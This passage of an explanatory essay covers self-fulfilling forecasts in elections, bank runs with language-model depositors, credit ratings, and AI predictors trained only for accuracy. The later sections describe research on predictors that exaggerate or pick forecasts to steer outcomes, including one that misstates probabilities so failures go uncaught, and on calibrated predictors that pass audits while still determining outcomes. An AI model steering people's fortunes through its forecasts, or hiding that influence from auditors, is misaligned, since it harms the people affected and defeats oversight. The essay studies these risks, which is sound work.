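| 0, 60, 40 | Ash's supporters switch to Birch | Birch |
| 30, 30, 40 | Nobody switches, since neither looks stronger | Cedar |

A small change in expectations can make a supporter of Birch switch to Ash. Suppose this voter values a Birch victory at 10, an Ash victory at 8 and a Cedar victory at 0. A single vote matters only if it breaks a tie, and Ash and Birch cannot tie for first place because an even split of sixty votes leaves both behind Cedar. Let q be the voter's credence that, if the vote matters, the tie is between Ash and Cedar. A vote for Ash is then worth 8q and a vote for Birch 10(1 − q), so Ash is the better choice when q is above 10/18, or about 56 per cent. A voter who starts out thinking Ash and Birch equally likely to be in contention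 needs to move by less than six percentage points. If an Ash victory were worth only 5, the threshold would be 67 per cent, so forecasts more easily change the votes of people who see little difference between Ash and Birch.

This voter never comes to like Ash any better. Myerson and Weber make the same distinction between campaigning meant to change voters' preferences and campaigning meant to change only their view of which candidates are viable. A speech about Ash's virtues is the first kind, while a table of polling figures can serve as the second if voters trust it and trust that other voters will act on it.

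Forsythe, Myerson, Weber and a colleague (1993) tested this situation in the laboratory in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*. They paid participants according to who won, so that everyone's preferences were known. As in the example, a majority of less than two-thirds divided its support between two similar candidates, and the largest single bloc wanted a third whom the majority liked least. The theory for these elections agrees with the example. Rietz explains in *Three-way Experimental Election Results* that if one of the two similar candidates looks strong and the other weak, every majority voter should vote for the strong one.

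Polls before the vote significantly reduced the number of elections that the third candidate won. The winner was usually whichever of the two similar candidates was listed first on the poll and the ballot. List position is unrelated to a candidate's merits but, much like the coin in the call market, it gave the majority something that everyone could see and use to coordinate.

However, these polls reported what voters in the same election said they would do, rather than random results. Their effect therefore combines real information with equilibrium selection, and the experiment does not show how much effect an invented poll would have had. In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996), voters also appeared to answer polls strategically as well as to vote strategically, which suggests that some were using their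 answers to influence the others. By the end of a series of elections, most votes fitted a single equilibrium, but different groups arrived at different ones.

Past elections could coordinate voters, as polls could. In the 1993 experiment, majority voters who had been through several identical elections together learned to concentrate their votes on one of their two candidates. When there were polls, the two candidates often took turns winning. A forecaster who wanted Ash to win every time would have had to overcome this pattern, and might well have failed.

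The forecaster in the example has no neutral option. A forecast that Ash will win gives Ash's supporters their first choice and Birch's supporters their second, and a forecast that Birch will win does the reverse. Publishing no forecast may leave the majority divided, in which case Cedar wins. In the bank-run game, one could instruct the forecaster to prefer calm, since every depositor would agree, but there is no instruction that every voter would agree on here.

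### AI agents as the audience

The readers of a forecast may be AI systems acting for investors or customers. There is some evidence on how well language models coordinate with one another, but it does not come from experiments with forecasts.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and 16 language models did open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some were rewarded for any valid answer, some for giving the same answer as another participant of their own kind, and some for giving a different one. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model agreed 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies of a model still agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for people. Pairs of different models showed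 the same pattern, but more weakly.

Similar behavior among AI agents could strengthen or weaken a forecaster's position. Human depositors differ in how much risk they tolerate and how far they trust a forecast, so a slightly gloomier forecast usually moves only a few more of them, and the response function rises gradually. Copies of one model may all react at nearly the same point, which would make the response function close to a step, with everyone staying on one side and everyone leaving on the other. A forecast that nobody will leave and a forecast that everybody will leave could then both come true. But if agents already converge on an answer without a forecast, a forecast may not change the outcome, as happened with human depositors when the bank's payments made the choice obvious.

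The FRAIL simulations offer some support for the second possibility. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) put fifteen copies of a language model in charge of deposits at a simulated bank for twelve rounds, and ran this five times with each of seven models. Each depositor saw its own position and the bank's public finances as of the previous round. The bank could survive if enough depositors stayed, but it failed in 27 of the 35 episodes, or 77 per cent. Five of the seven models had the same result in every episode. Four lost the bank each time, and one, a DeepSeek model, saved it each time.

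FRAIL did not test published forecasts. In these baseline episodes, depositors could not communicate, and nobody told them what the others were expected to do. The 77 per cent figure therefore measures how fragile such a bank is under those conditions, and is not evidence that a forecast could cause or prevent its failure.

Other versions of the simulation show that the bank runs were not inevitable. When depositors could form coalitions whose members bound themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26 per cent overall, and from 100 per cent to zero for two of the models. Agents outside an agreement also reacted to what they could see of it. One Claude depositor, in its written reasoning, cited the certified total of commitments as a sign of stability and put its own probability of withdrawing at 5 per cent. But agents might reasonably give much less weight to a forecast that depositors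 will stay, because a forecast does not prevent withdrawals as a binding commitment does.

Several other studies come close to the missing experiment. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026), language-model depositors read one another's posts, and denser connections between them made withdrawal cascades faster and more likely. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) varied how many of the others' past actions each of ten copies of a small model could observe. In its stag hunt, the copies reached the good outcome almost regardless of what they saw. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) is perhaps the closest because it corrupts the public record of what other agents chose in a stag hunt, but agents may treat a false report about the past differently from a prediction about the future.

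No published experiment appears to have given AI agents a forecast of their own collective behaviour and varied that forecast. FRAIL could easily be adapted to do this, because its depositors already state a probability of withdrawing in every round. An experimenter could add a one-line forecast to the public information, try a range of figures, and plot the average stated probability against them to estimate the response function.

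Rajan and Ruaño object to explaining bank runs by sunspots. They argue that because a sunspot comes unexpectedly, a supervisor cannot measure a bank's exposure to it or run a stress test against it. This is a fair objection to explaining a past crisis by a signal that nobody had identified beforehand. It applies less to a regular forecast whose publisher, timing and range of possible values are known in advance.

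### When a signal selects an outcome

Together, the experiments support four conditions for a signal to select an outcome. People must share an understanding of which outcome the signal stands for, and they must think that the others have seen it or something very like it. They must be unsure what the others will do without it, and they must have few rival signals to look at. These conditions make selection more likely but do not guarantee it; some bank-run groups drifted away from their forecasts.

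A numerical forecast from a widely used AI system could meet the first two conditions simply by being clear and popular. The other two depend on the audience and what else it can observe, so they may already hold even if the forecaster is not persuasive. For example, a single poll is less likely to sway voters who can consult a dozen conflicting polls than voters who have only that one.

Wording could still help slightly, for instance by making a forecast more prominent or its source more credible. But an experiment by Cason and Sharma, summarised by Fehr and colleagues, suggests that some of the resistance comes from doubt about whether others will comply. Participants in a two-person game received recommendations that would benefit them if their partners also complied, and about 80 per cent followed them. Compliance was higher among those who knew their partner was a machine that would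 always obey. The recommendation was argued no better for them, and the only difference was how sure they could be of their partner.

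## Credit ratings that are accurate whichever way they fall

Most of the forecasts in these experiments were random, so no forecaster had a reputation to lose. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's do have reputations to lose. They use letter grades to forecast how likely a borrower is to default, meaning to stop paying its debts. Many debt contracts contain rating triggers, clauses that worsen the borrower's terms after a downgrade, and in a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5 per cent of firms reported having them. A firm whose rating falls pays more interest, which makes default more attractive to its owners, and the higher chance of default can justify the lower rating. Manso (2013) models this loop in *Feedback effects of credit ratings*.

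The agencies found the loop hard to deal with. Enron, which had several rating triggers, collapsed in late 2001. Days later, Standard & Poor's explained in a report why its ratings typically ignored such clauses: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But Manso points out that ignoring them makes ratings inaccurate, because two otherwise identical firms with different triggers will default at different times. Standard & Poor's reissued the report with a correction in 2004, accepting that ratings could reflect triggers but leaving the question of circularity open.

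### Two accurate ratings for one firm

In a simplified example, a firm's earnings next year are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and its owners will default if earnings do not cover the interest. The interest is 10 if the firm has a good rating and 30 if it has a bad one. The agency's rule is to give a good rating when the probability of default is below 20 per cent. That probability is 10 per cent with a good rating and 30 per cent with a bad one, so either rating would be accurate. Only one rating would be accurate if the whole range of earnings were more than 10 higher or at least 10 lower.

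| Range of earnings | Default probability if rated good | Default probability if rated bad | Accurate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 115 | 0% | 15% | good |
| 0 to 100 | 10% | 30% | either |
| −9 to 91 | 19% | 39% | either |
| −11 to 89 | 21% | 41% | bad |

Manso's model replaces the single year with a cash flow that varies randomly over time and that everyone can observe. The firm's interest payments depend on its current rating. When cash flow falls short of the interest, the owners must cover the difference, which is worth doing only while they expect cash flow to improve. They therefore choose a level of cash flow, the default boundary, at which they will stop paying and let the firm default. The more interest they pay, the higher they set this boundary.

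The agency only wants to be accurate. Each rating stands for a range of default probabilities over a fixed period, and the agency works out how much cash flow a firm needs to qualify for each. If the owners decide to default at a higher level of cash flow, the firm needs more cash flow to be equally safe, so the agency must raise its requirements. Those stricter requirements in turn lead the owners to default earlier.

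Manso proves that a game of this kind always has a most lenient and a strictest equilibrium. The most lenient can be found by starting with an agency that gives every firm the top rating, working out when the owners would default, then what the agency would have to require to be accurate, then when the owners would default under those requirements, and so on. The default boundary and the requirements can only rise from one round to the next, and they settle at the most lenient equilibrium. If the agency instead starts by giving every firm the lowest rating, the boundary and the requirements can only fall, and they settle at the strictest equilibrium. If the two equilibria coincide, there is only one accurate way to rate the firm.

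Manso's 2011 version of the paper gives a numerical example. The firm's cash flow tends to return to an average of 1. Its after-tax interest is 0.75 with the better of two ratings and 1.3 with the worse, so with the worse rating it owes more interest than it earns on average. Bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the firm's value. In the strictest of the example's three equilibria, the present value of expected bankruptcy losses is about 10 per cent of the firm's assets, and in the most lenient it is close to zero.

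Ratings are equally accurate in all three, so an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the one in which the firm is most likely to survive. Manso argues that the agency should also care about survival, and suggests that the firm pay it a small fee for as long as the firm stays in business. The fee would have to be much too small to make an inaccurate rating worthwhile, but it would give the agency a reason to choose the lenient ratings. By choosing them, the agency would steer the outcome without giving up accuracy. Leniency is better in this model because bankruptcy is the only source of waste. Manso accepts that strict ratings might be preferable if, for example, the owners could also change the firm's investments.

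A rating agency does not have a choice of accurate ratings for every firm whose interest payments depend on its rating. Manso finds only one equilibrium when cash flow follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard assumption under which changes in cash flow are permanent and proportional to its size. Multiple equilibria appear in the numerical example, where cash flow returns to an average, as several empirical studies have found real earnings do.

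### Sudden downgrades, stress tests and rival agencies

Multiple equilibria can make an accurate agency's ratings change abruptly. Suppose the firm in the third row of the table has a good rating and a 19 per cent chance of default. If its average earnings fall by 2, to the level in the fourth row, a good rating would no longer be accurate, because the firm would have a 21 per cent chance of default even with that rating. The agency must downgrade the firm, which raises the chance of default to 41 per cent. The small fall in earnings has more than doubled the risk, although both ratings were accurate. In Manso's full model, a small shock can eliminate the lenient equilibrium and cause a downgrade of several grades at once, or even immediate default.

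An agency can also select the strict equilibrium by being cautious. After Enron, Moody's announced that it would test whether firms could survive if their rating triggers went off. In the example, a bad rating would give a firm with earnings of 0 to 100 a 30 per cent chance of default, which is above the limit for a good rating. If the agency downgrades the firm for that reason, the bad rating will be accurate and the test will seem to have worked, but a good rating would have been accurate too.

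Manso adds a second agency and assumes that each wants to be more accurate than the other. The result depends on which rating the debt contract uses when they disagree. Suppose both agencies rate the firm good, and the contract uses the lower rating. If one agency switches to bad, the interest rises to 30 and the chance of default rises to 30 percent, which makes that agency right and its rival wrong. Only the strict equilibrium therefore lasts. If the contract uses the higher rating, the same reasoning leaves only the lenient one. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. Competition thus prevents any single agency from choosing the outcome, but the contract's wording may determine it instead, often for the worse.

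### Investors who understand the agency

In Manso's model, a lower rating raises the interest bill whatever investors think of it. *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2016) instead lets investors decide how to interpret the rating. A government has short-term debt coming due, and each creditor can either take repayment or renew the loan. The government defaults if the share of creditors who take repayment is larger than its reserves, θ, measured as a fraction of the debt. If everyone knew θ and it lay between 0 and 1, there could be a run or no run, depending on what creditors expected each other to do, as with a bank.

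Private information can remove this multiplicity. Suppose nobody knows θ, but each creditor has a private estimate that is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance β of it. A creditor with a very pessimistic estimate takes the cash whatever the others do. A creditor with a slightly less pessimistic estimate knows that some others probably have very pessimistic ones and will take the cash, so this creditor does too. The same reasoning then applies to creditors with progressively better estimates. It also works in the other direction, starting from creditors with very optimistic estimates, who always lend. Under the model's assumptions about β, the two lines of reasoning meet at a single cut-off.

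Let x* be that cut-off, and let θ* be the level of reserves below which the government defaults. Creditors will lend again only if they think repayment has a probability of at least λ, a number that rises when they need cash urgently. For a creditor whose estimate is exactly x*, the probability of repayment must equal λ:

(x* + β − θ*) / 2β = λ.

If reserves are exactly θ*, the share of creditors with estimates below x*, all of whom take the cash, must equal those reserves:

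(x* + β − θ*) / 2β = θ*.

The left-hand sides are the same, so θ* = λ. If λ is 0.7, the government defaults whenever its reserves are below 70 per cent of the debt, and otherwise survives. If a forecaster knew the reserves but nobody heard the forecast, only one forecast would be correct.

Holden and colleagues then add an agency with a noisy estimate of its own. It publishes a good or a bad rating and gains only if the rating proves right. The rating's effect depends on how badly creditors need cash. When they need it urgently, those still undecided about lending must have fairly optimistic estimates. They learn little from a good rating, but a bad one contradicts what they believed and may change their decision. An agency with a borderline estimate is therefore more likely to be right if it publishes a bad rating. When cash is plentiful, the same reasoning favours a good rating. Holden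 and colleagues conclude that ratings make default more likely when the risk is already high and less likely when it is low, even though the agency does not care whether the government defaults. If the agency's information is poor enough compared with the creditors', its ratings have no effect in a middle range.

An earlier version, *An Equilibrium Model of Credit Rating Agencies* (2013), allows finer grades and finds that the agency will not use them. If the agency thinks default is 50 per cent likely and says so, it gets only partial credit whatever happens. A gloomier rating makes default more likely, and with it full credit. In equilibrium, the ratings reveal only whether the agency's estimate is above or below a cut-off. Part of this exaggeration comes from the model's reward rule, which would favour extreme ratings even if nobody read them. For example, when default is 60 per cent likely,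 a forecast of certain default earns 0.6 on average, while an honest forecast of 60 per cent earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

The two models also differ on fees. Holden and colleagues find that investors discount good ratings from an agency they know to favour borrowers, and take its bad ratings more seriously. A large enough bias towards borrowers can therefore cause defaults. In Manso's model, the fee only breaks ties, and it works through an interest rate that does not depend on whether investors trust the agency. Holden and colleagues accept that Manso's argument may be realistic for institutions that must sell a bond when its rating falls too far.

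### When a public rating restores the choice

If private information leaves only one equilibrium, a rating has less to select. But a rating is public, so it gives investors something in common again. Bannier and Tyrell (2005), in *Modelling the role of credit rating agencies*, show how these effects compete in a similar model with normally distributed information. They measure precision as one divided by the variance. Let a be the precision of what everyone already knows about the firm, b the precision of each investor's private information, and d the precision of the rating. A single equilibrium is guaranteed without a rating if

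b > a² / 2π,

and with a rating if

b > (a + d)² / 2π.

For example, if a = 2 and b = 1, the equilibrium is unique without a rating, because b exceeds the required 0.64. A rating with d = 1 raises the requirement to b > 1.43, which b no longer meets, so there may be several equilibria. A precise enough forecast can therefore restore the choice among equilibria that private information had removed.

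The Oslo model includes an extreme case of the same thing. If the agency knows the reserves exactly and they lie between 0 and 1, its rating alone can decide whether the government defaults. The agency is certain to be right whichever rating it gives, so accuracy again gives it no reason to prefer one. Holden and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agency's information is noisy enough.

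Bannier and Tyrell are more optimistic about keeping a single equilibrium. An agency that also wants to stay close to its rivals' ratings and keep its customers in business will put less of its own information into the rating, which makes the second condition easier to meet. Investors may also respond to a precise rating by doing more of their own research, which raises b. Whether they do enough will vary by market, and research is costly.

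### A rating in the laboratory

Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2025), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, tested how a rating affects people who also have private information. Each participant in a group of five received 100 points to keep or spend on a firm's bond. The firm started with between −400 and 200 points of internal funds, and each buyer added 100. A computer then made the firm's decision based on the total.

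| Firm's total funds | What the firm does | Average payment to each buyer |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | defaults | 0 |
| 0 to just under 300 | takes a high-risk project | 40 |
| 300 or more | takes a low-risk project | 180 |

Everyone saw a private estimate of the firm's internal funds that was accurate to within 30 points. Half the participants also saw a public rating, which was A if the funds were at least −31 and B otherwise. The instructions explained this rule and said that the agency expected A-rated firms to take the low-risk project and B-rated firms to default. But a firm with funds of −50, which would receive a B, could still take the low-risk project if four of the five people bought its bond.

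In theory, this game has a single equilibrium with or without the rating, but the rating moves it. Participants should buy if their estimate is above 14 without a rating, and if the estimate is above −5 with an A rating. A rating can therefore change the outcome even when there is no second equilibrium to select.

In a 2023 version of the paper, with 230 students in Barcelona, Bayona and colleagues report that firms qualifying for a B attracted an average of 0.40 buyers when participants saw the rating and 0.83 when they did not. Firms qualifying for an A attracted 4.33 buyers with the rating shown and 4.03 without it, a difference that is not significant in a stricter test comparing whole sessions. With ratings, 43 per cent of firms took the low-risk project, compared with 36 per cent without. In the 2025 version, they find that good ratings also allowed some firms to gamble on the high-risk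 project when they would otherwise have defaulted, but that the overall effect was positive.

Before each decision, participants estimated the firm's funds and how many others would buy. An A rating raised both estimates and a B lowered them, but participants' decisions were better predicted by how many others they expected to buy. One more buyer is worth as much to the firm as 100 more points of internal funds. Yet among participants who saw ratings, expecting one more buyer had more than twice the estimated effect on their decisions as believing the firm had 100 more points. Nobody earned anything for accurate estimates, so some participants may have stated beliefs that fitted a choice they had already made. Even so, the results suggest that the rating influenced decisions mainly by changing what people expected others to do.

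### Where a rating gets its force

Carvalho, Laux and Pereira (2014), in *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating Announcements?*, report evidence that downgrades influence later defaults by real companies. This supports the loop in Manso's model but does not show that a company could have had two accurate ratings. The effect of the rating would also have to be large enough to move the company from one range of default probabilities to another.

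An agency needs very little skill with words to have such an effect. A rating contains no argument, and a contract that ties interest to the rating applies even if both lender and borrower think the agency is wrong. When the effect depends on investors' beliefs, the agency needs credibility, as the Oslo results on bias show. But an investor who doubts a downgrade may still have good reason to sell if other investors are likely to act on it.

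Two studies that Manso cites come close to separating a rating's influence from the information it carries. One found that some bonds on which the agencies disagreed rose abnormally in price when a 2005 change in the rules for the Lehman Brothers bond indices moved them from high-yield to investment grade. The other found that after American regulators began to recognise the ratings of an agency called Dominion, borrowing costs fell for firms that Dominion rated more highly than the other recognised agencies did. Dominion did not need to become more persuasive for its ratings to gain this influence, so a test of its persuasive skill could have missed the change.

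## AI predictors trained only for accuracy

Manso proposes paying a rating agency a small fee to break the tie between equally accurate ratings. A developer who trains an AI predictor only for accuracy adds no comparable incentive. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the predictor still has to publish one, and something other than the developer's instructions determines its choice.

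Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely a startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. If the oracle declined to answer, the chance of success would be 40 per cent. If it answers p, the chance becomes

R(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9),

so the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The slopes there are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79, so 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and 0.8 is not.

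A common measure of accuracy is the squared error (p − y)², where y is 1 if the startup succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to separate two sources of error. The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's squared error in estimating the event's probability. The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and is largest when q = 1/2.

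A self-consistent forecast has p = q, so its expected error is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8. Someone choosing among the three for accuracy alone would rule out 0.8 and then have no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1, even though the startup is nine times as likely to succeed if the forecast is 0.9.

### How a starting point can break the tie

Suppose the oracle advises a long series of similar startups, each time publishing the success rate that its last forecast produced. Starting from 0.4, the forecasts fall to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, and settle at 0.1. Starting from 0.85, they rise slowly to 0.855 and 0.859, pass 0.89 after eleven rounds, and approach 0.9. Forecasts that start at 0.79 also move towards 0.1, while those that start at 0.81 move towards 0.9.

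The only goal in this procedure is to match the last result. The natural neutral starting point is 0.4, the chance of success without a forecast, but starting there still lowers the startups' chance of success to 10 per cent. The oracle's final forecasts are exactly right, but the founders would have been four times as likely to succeed without any forecasts.

In a real system, the starting point would probably come from historical data. An oracle trained on data from a period when most startups failed would start with a low estimate of a startup's chance of success, and its forecasts could keep startups failing after the original causes were gone.

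### What deliberate steering adds

A competitor who controlled the oracle and wanted the startup to fail could publish 0.1. The competitor would need to know enough about the response function to see that either 0.1 or 0.9 would be accurate if published, and to prefer one of the results. Even a very weak preference would be enough, because the two forecasts have the same expected error. The competitor would not need to make an argument about the startup's product or word the announcement skillfully.

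Someone with a rougher idea of the response function could steer the outcome by choosing the starting forecast. Any starting forecast comfortably above 0.8 would work, since repeated updating would move it to the intended self-consistent forecast.

The investors must still trust the oracle, but it can gain their trust through accurate forecasts, and its forecast will be accurate whether it publishes 0.1 or 0.9.

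Learning the response function may be the hardest part. As Heitzig points out, only the forecast that the oracle publishes can be checked against an outcome. An oracle that has always published 0.1 has no data on how investors respond to 0.9. It would have to infer their response from other cases or from a good understanding of investors, which is harder than predicting what will happen after the usual forecast.

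### Why the most accurate forecast may be wrong

The oracle discussed so far chooses among forecasts that come true. Oesterheld and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy generally does not lead to such forecasts.

The argument starts from proper scoring rules, which score forecasts so that a forecaster who cannot affect the event expects the best score by reporting the true probability. Squared error is one example, where lower is better. But a forecaster who can affect the event can improve the score either by matching the forecast to the true probability or by making the event easier to predict. A slightly inaccurate forecast can therefore have a better expected score if it pushes the event's probability closer to 0 or 1.

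This happens even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. Take a weak response function, R(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p, for which only 0.3 comes true. Publishing 0.3 gives an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Publishing 0.2 makes the true chance 0.275, and the expected error is

(0.2 − 0.275)² + 0.275 × 0.725 = 0.205.

The forecast of 0.2 is wrong by 7.5 percentage points and scores better than the truth. Setting the derivative of the expected error to zero gives the general condition for the best forecast between 0 and 1:

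p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½).

The gap between the best forecast and the truth equals the slope of the response function times the forecast's distance from one half. Where a higher forecast raises the outcome, the best forecast is therefore more extreme than the truth. It can be self-consistent only if the slope at that forecast is zero or the forecast is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there is a response function that has only one self-consistent forecast but gives a different forecast a better score. They also prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent.

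In the startup example, the incentive to exaggerate leads all the way to the ends of the scale.

| Published forecast | True chance of success | Error from the mistake | Error from uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

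An oracle that minimised expected error would announce either certain failure or certain success, and either forecast would be off by five percentage points. The two still tie here, but only because this curve is symmetric. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent also tie, with an expected error of 0.09. But announcing that there will certainly be no run gives an expected error of 0.081, and announcing a certain run gives the lowest, 0.054. A newspaper AI that minimised squared error, taking its own influence into account, would therefore announce a certain run and cause one about 95 per cent of the time.

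The scoring rule also affects which forecast the predictor chooses. Developers train language models with the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In the startup example, this score breaks the tie in favour of success. The best forecast is about 0.975, which makes the true chance 0.944 and has an expected penalty of 0.232. The best pessimistic forecast, about 0.02, has an expected penalty of 0.255. So whether a startup succeeds or a bank fails can depend on small asymmetries in how readers react and on a scoring rule chosen for unrelated reasons.

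To see how large such mistakes might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for events with five possible outcomes and found the best forecast under a squared-error rule in 948 of them. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These calculations assume an ideal score-maximiser in a toy setting, so they indicate what the rule rewards, not how existing systems behave.

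For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. These rules reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, as if a human forecaster could earn millions of dollars near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this in general. Even where these rules work, they favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so they correct the exaggeration but still push the outcome in one direction.

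Boeken and colleagues instead propose scoring only the forecaster's own mistake, (p − q)². Every self-consistent forecast then scores a perfect zero, including the unstable 0.8, and there is nothing to gain from making the event more predictable. Since nobody observes q directly, the scorer has to estimate it from at least two outcomes that follow the same forecast. With n outcomes of which a share s are successes, the estimate is

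(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1),

where the subtraction removes the gap that luck alone would produce on average. This could work for a series of similar startups but not for a single one. It would also leave the oracle with three equally good forecasts, and so with even less guidance about which to publish than squared error gave it.

### The attraction of predictable outcomes

*Conditioning Predictive Models* applies the same reasoning to the stock market. Developers train a model on past prices and news, ask it for the price of a stock a year from now, and buy or sell according to the answer. If the model takes those trades into account, it may have several self-consistent answers. One might be a forecast that the market will decline, which causes a sell-off that makes the market decline.

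The larger risk the paper describes is that such a model would favour predictable outcomes over good ones. The model need not plan ahead to do this, because even one that optimises only the accuracy of each single forecast does best by picking an outcome that many causes push towards. The paper notes that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. In the startup example, success and failure are equally predictable. But if the optimistic self-consistent forecast were 0.7 instead of 0.9, its expected error would be 0.21, compared with 0.09 for the forecast of failure. A model choosing between those two forecasts on accuracy alone would pick failure.

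Boeken and colleagues describe a case, adapted from Othman and Sandholm, in which nobody would catch a false forecast. A decision-maker can take one of two actions and will pick whichever has the higher forecast of success. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. With honest forecasts, the decision-maker takes the first, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20 per cent for the first action and an honest 25 per cent for the second, the decision-maker takes the second. This halves the chance of success but lowers the expected error to about 0.19. No outcome contradicts the false forecast, because it concerns an action that the decision-maker did not take.

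People might limit the harm by refusing to act on forecasts of terrible outcomes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that the forecasts that remained self-consistent would then be those that look good to their readers, so a model searching for predictable futures would have reason to search for ones that merely look good. This would begin to require something like persuasive skill, since the model would need to know what readers find acceptable. The stock-price forecast doesn't require that skill, because traders have reason to act on it even when they dislike it.

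### Two kinds of training for accuracy

Whether a predictor would exploit its influence depends on how its developers train it. Treutlein and Hudson explain in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that two developers can use the same measure of accuracy and get predictors that behave quite differently.

One kind of training treats the outcome as given. After the oracle publishes a forecast p and the outcome y is observed, the training program shifts the next forecast slightly towards y, without accounting for whether a different forecast would have changed the outcome. In code, a stop-gradient prevents the training signal from passing through the outcome. On average the forecast moves towards R(p), so it can settle only where R(p) = p. Repeated updating moves the forecast all the way to R(p) in one step. Treutlein and Hudson prove that training with small enough steps settles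 at a self-consistent forecast if it starts close enough to one where the slope of the response function is below 1. A prediction market with many small traders comes close to the same result, because a trader who can barely move the price gains almost nothing by trying to change the event and does best by predicting it.

Another kind of training compares the scores of different published forecasts. A policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, varies the forecast and makes high-scoring versions more frequent. Q-learning estimates a score for every possible forecast and publishes the one with the best estimate. Each score reflects the forecast's effect on the outcome, so these methods reward influence as well as accuracy and lead to the exaggerated forecasts that Oesterheld and colleagues describe.

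In the startup example, suppose both kinds of training begin with a forecast of 0.6. That forecast makes the true chance of success about 0.54, so training that treats the outcome as given lowers the forecast until it reaches 0.1. But at 0.6 a slightly higher forecast has a slightly lower expected error, because it makes success more certain. Training that follows the whole expected error in small steps therefore raises the forecast until it reaches 1. The startup ends up with a 10 per cent chance of success under the first kind of training and a 95 per cent chance under the second, though both developers could truthfully describe their oracle as trained only for accuracy.

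A developer can also reward influence without meaning to. Treutlein and Hudson mention a search over training settings that keeps whichever setting produced the lowest total error. If anyone read the forecasts during those trials, the search will tend to keep settings under which the predictor made its task easier, even if each training step treated the outcome as given.

Language models learn mainly from text that already exists, and their predictions during training cannot change that text. The same is true of reinforcement learning on forecasting questions whose answers are already settled. Treutlein and Hudson find this somewhat reassuring, since a model gains nothing in training by learning to optimise outcomes through its forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* is less optimistic. Because the training data contain no case in which the model's forecast could have changed the result,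 they do not determine what the model will do once people start acting on its answers. The data also include people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and a model might learn to reason the same way. The risk is therefore probably greater for a predictor that keeps learning from live forecasts that people see than for one trained once on old data, but some risk remains for the latter.

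### A clean record

One might hope to detect the influence by examining the predictor's record. Perdomo gives strong reasons to doubt that this will work.

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Auditors can demand more, for example that this holds separately for software firms and restaurants, or for old and young founders. Equivalently, they can demand that no test in an agreed collection can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated by tossing a coin weighted by each forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find a predictor that passes such tests to any desired precision, however its forecasts affect the events. After n observed outcomes, the remaining discrepancy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many observations.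 This is about as fast as learning to predict events that the forecast does not affect.

One suitable method keeps a running tally of past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. If the tally shows that forecasts have been too low across the whole scale, the method publishes 1, and if they have been too high across the whole scale, it publishes 0. Otherwise it publishes a forecast at which the past errors balance out. A predictor using this method can determine what happens to the people it makes forecasts about, and pass every test in the collection, without estimating the response function or representing its own effect on anyone.

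Perdomo remarks that such a predictor may seem very good, and seem to have no influence on the data, to someone who sees only the forecasts and the outcomes. Comparing it with rivals is even more misleading. Suppose an oracle has published a 0.9 chance of success for each of a hundred of Heitzig's startups, and about ninety have succeeded. Its average squared error is about 0.09. A rival that would have published 0.1 looks much less accurate, with an error of about 0.73 on the same outcomes, but it would have been just as accurate as the oracle if the investors had read its forecasts instead.

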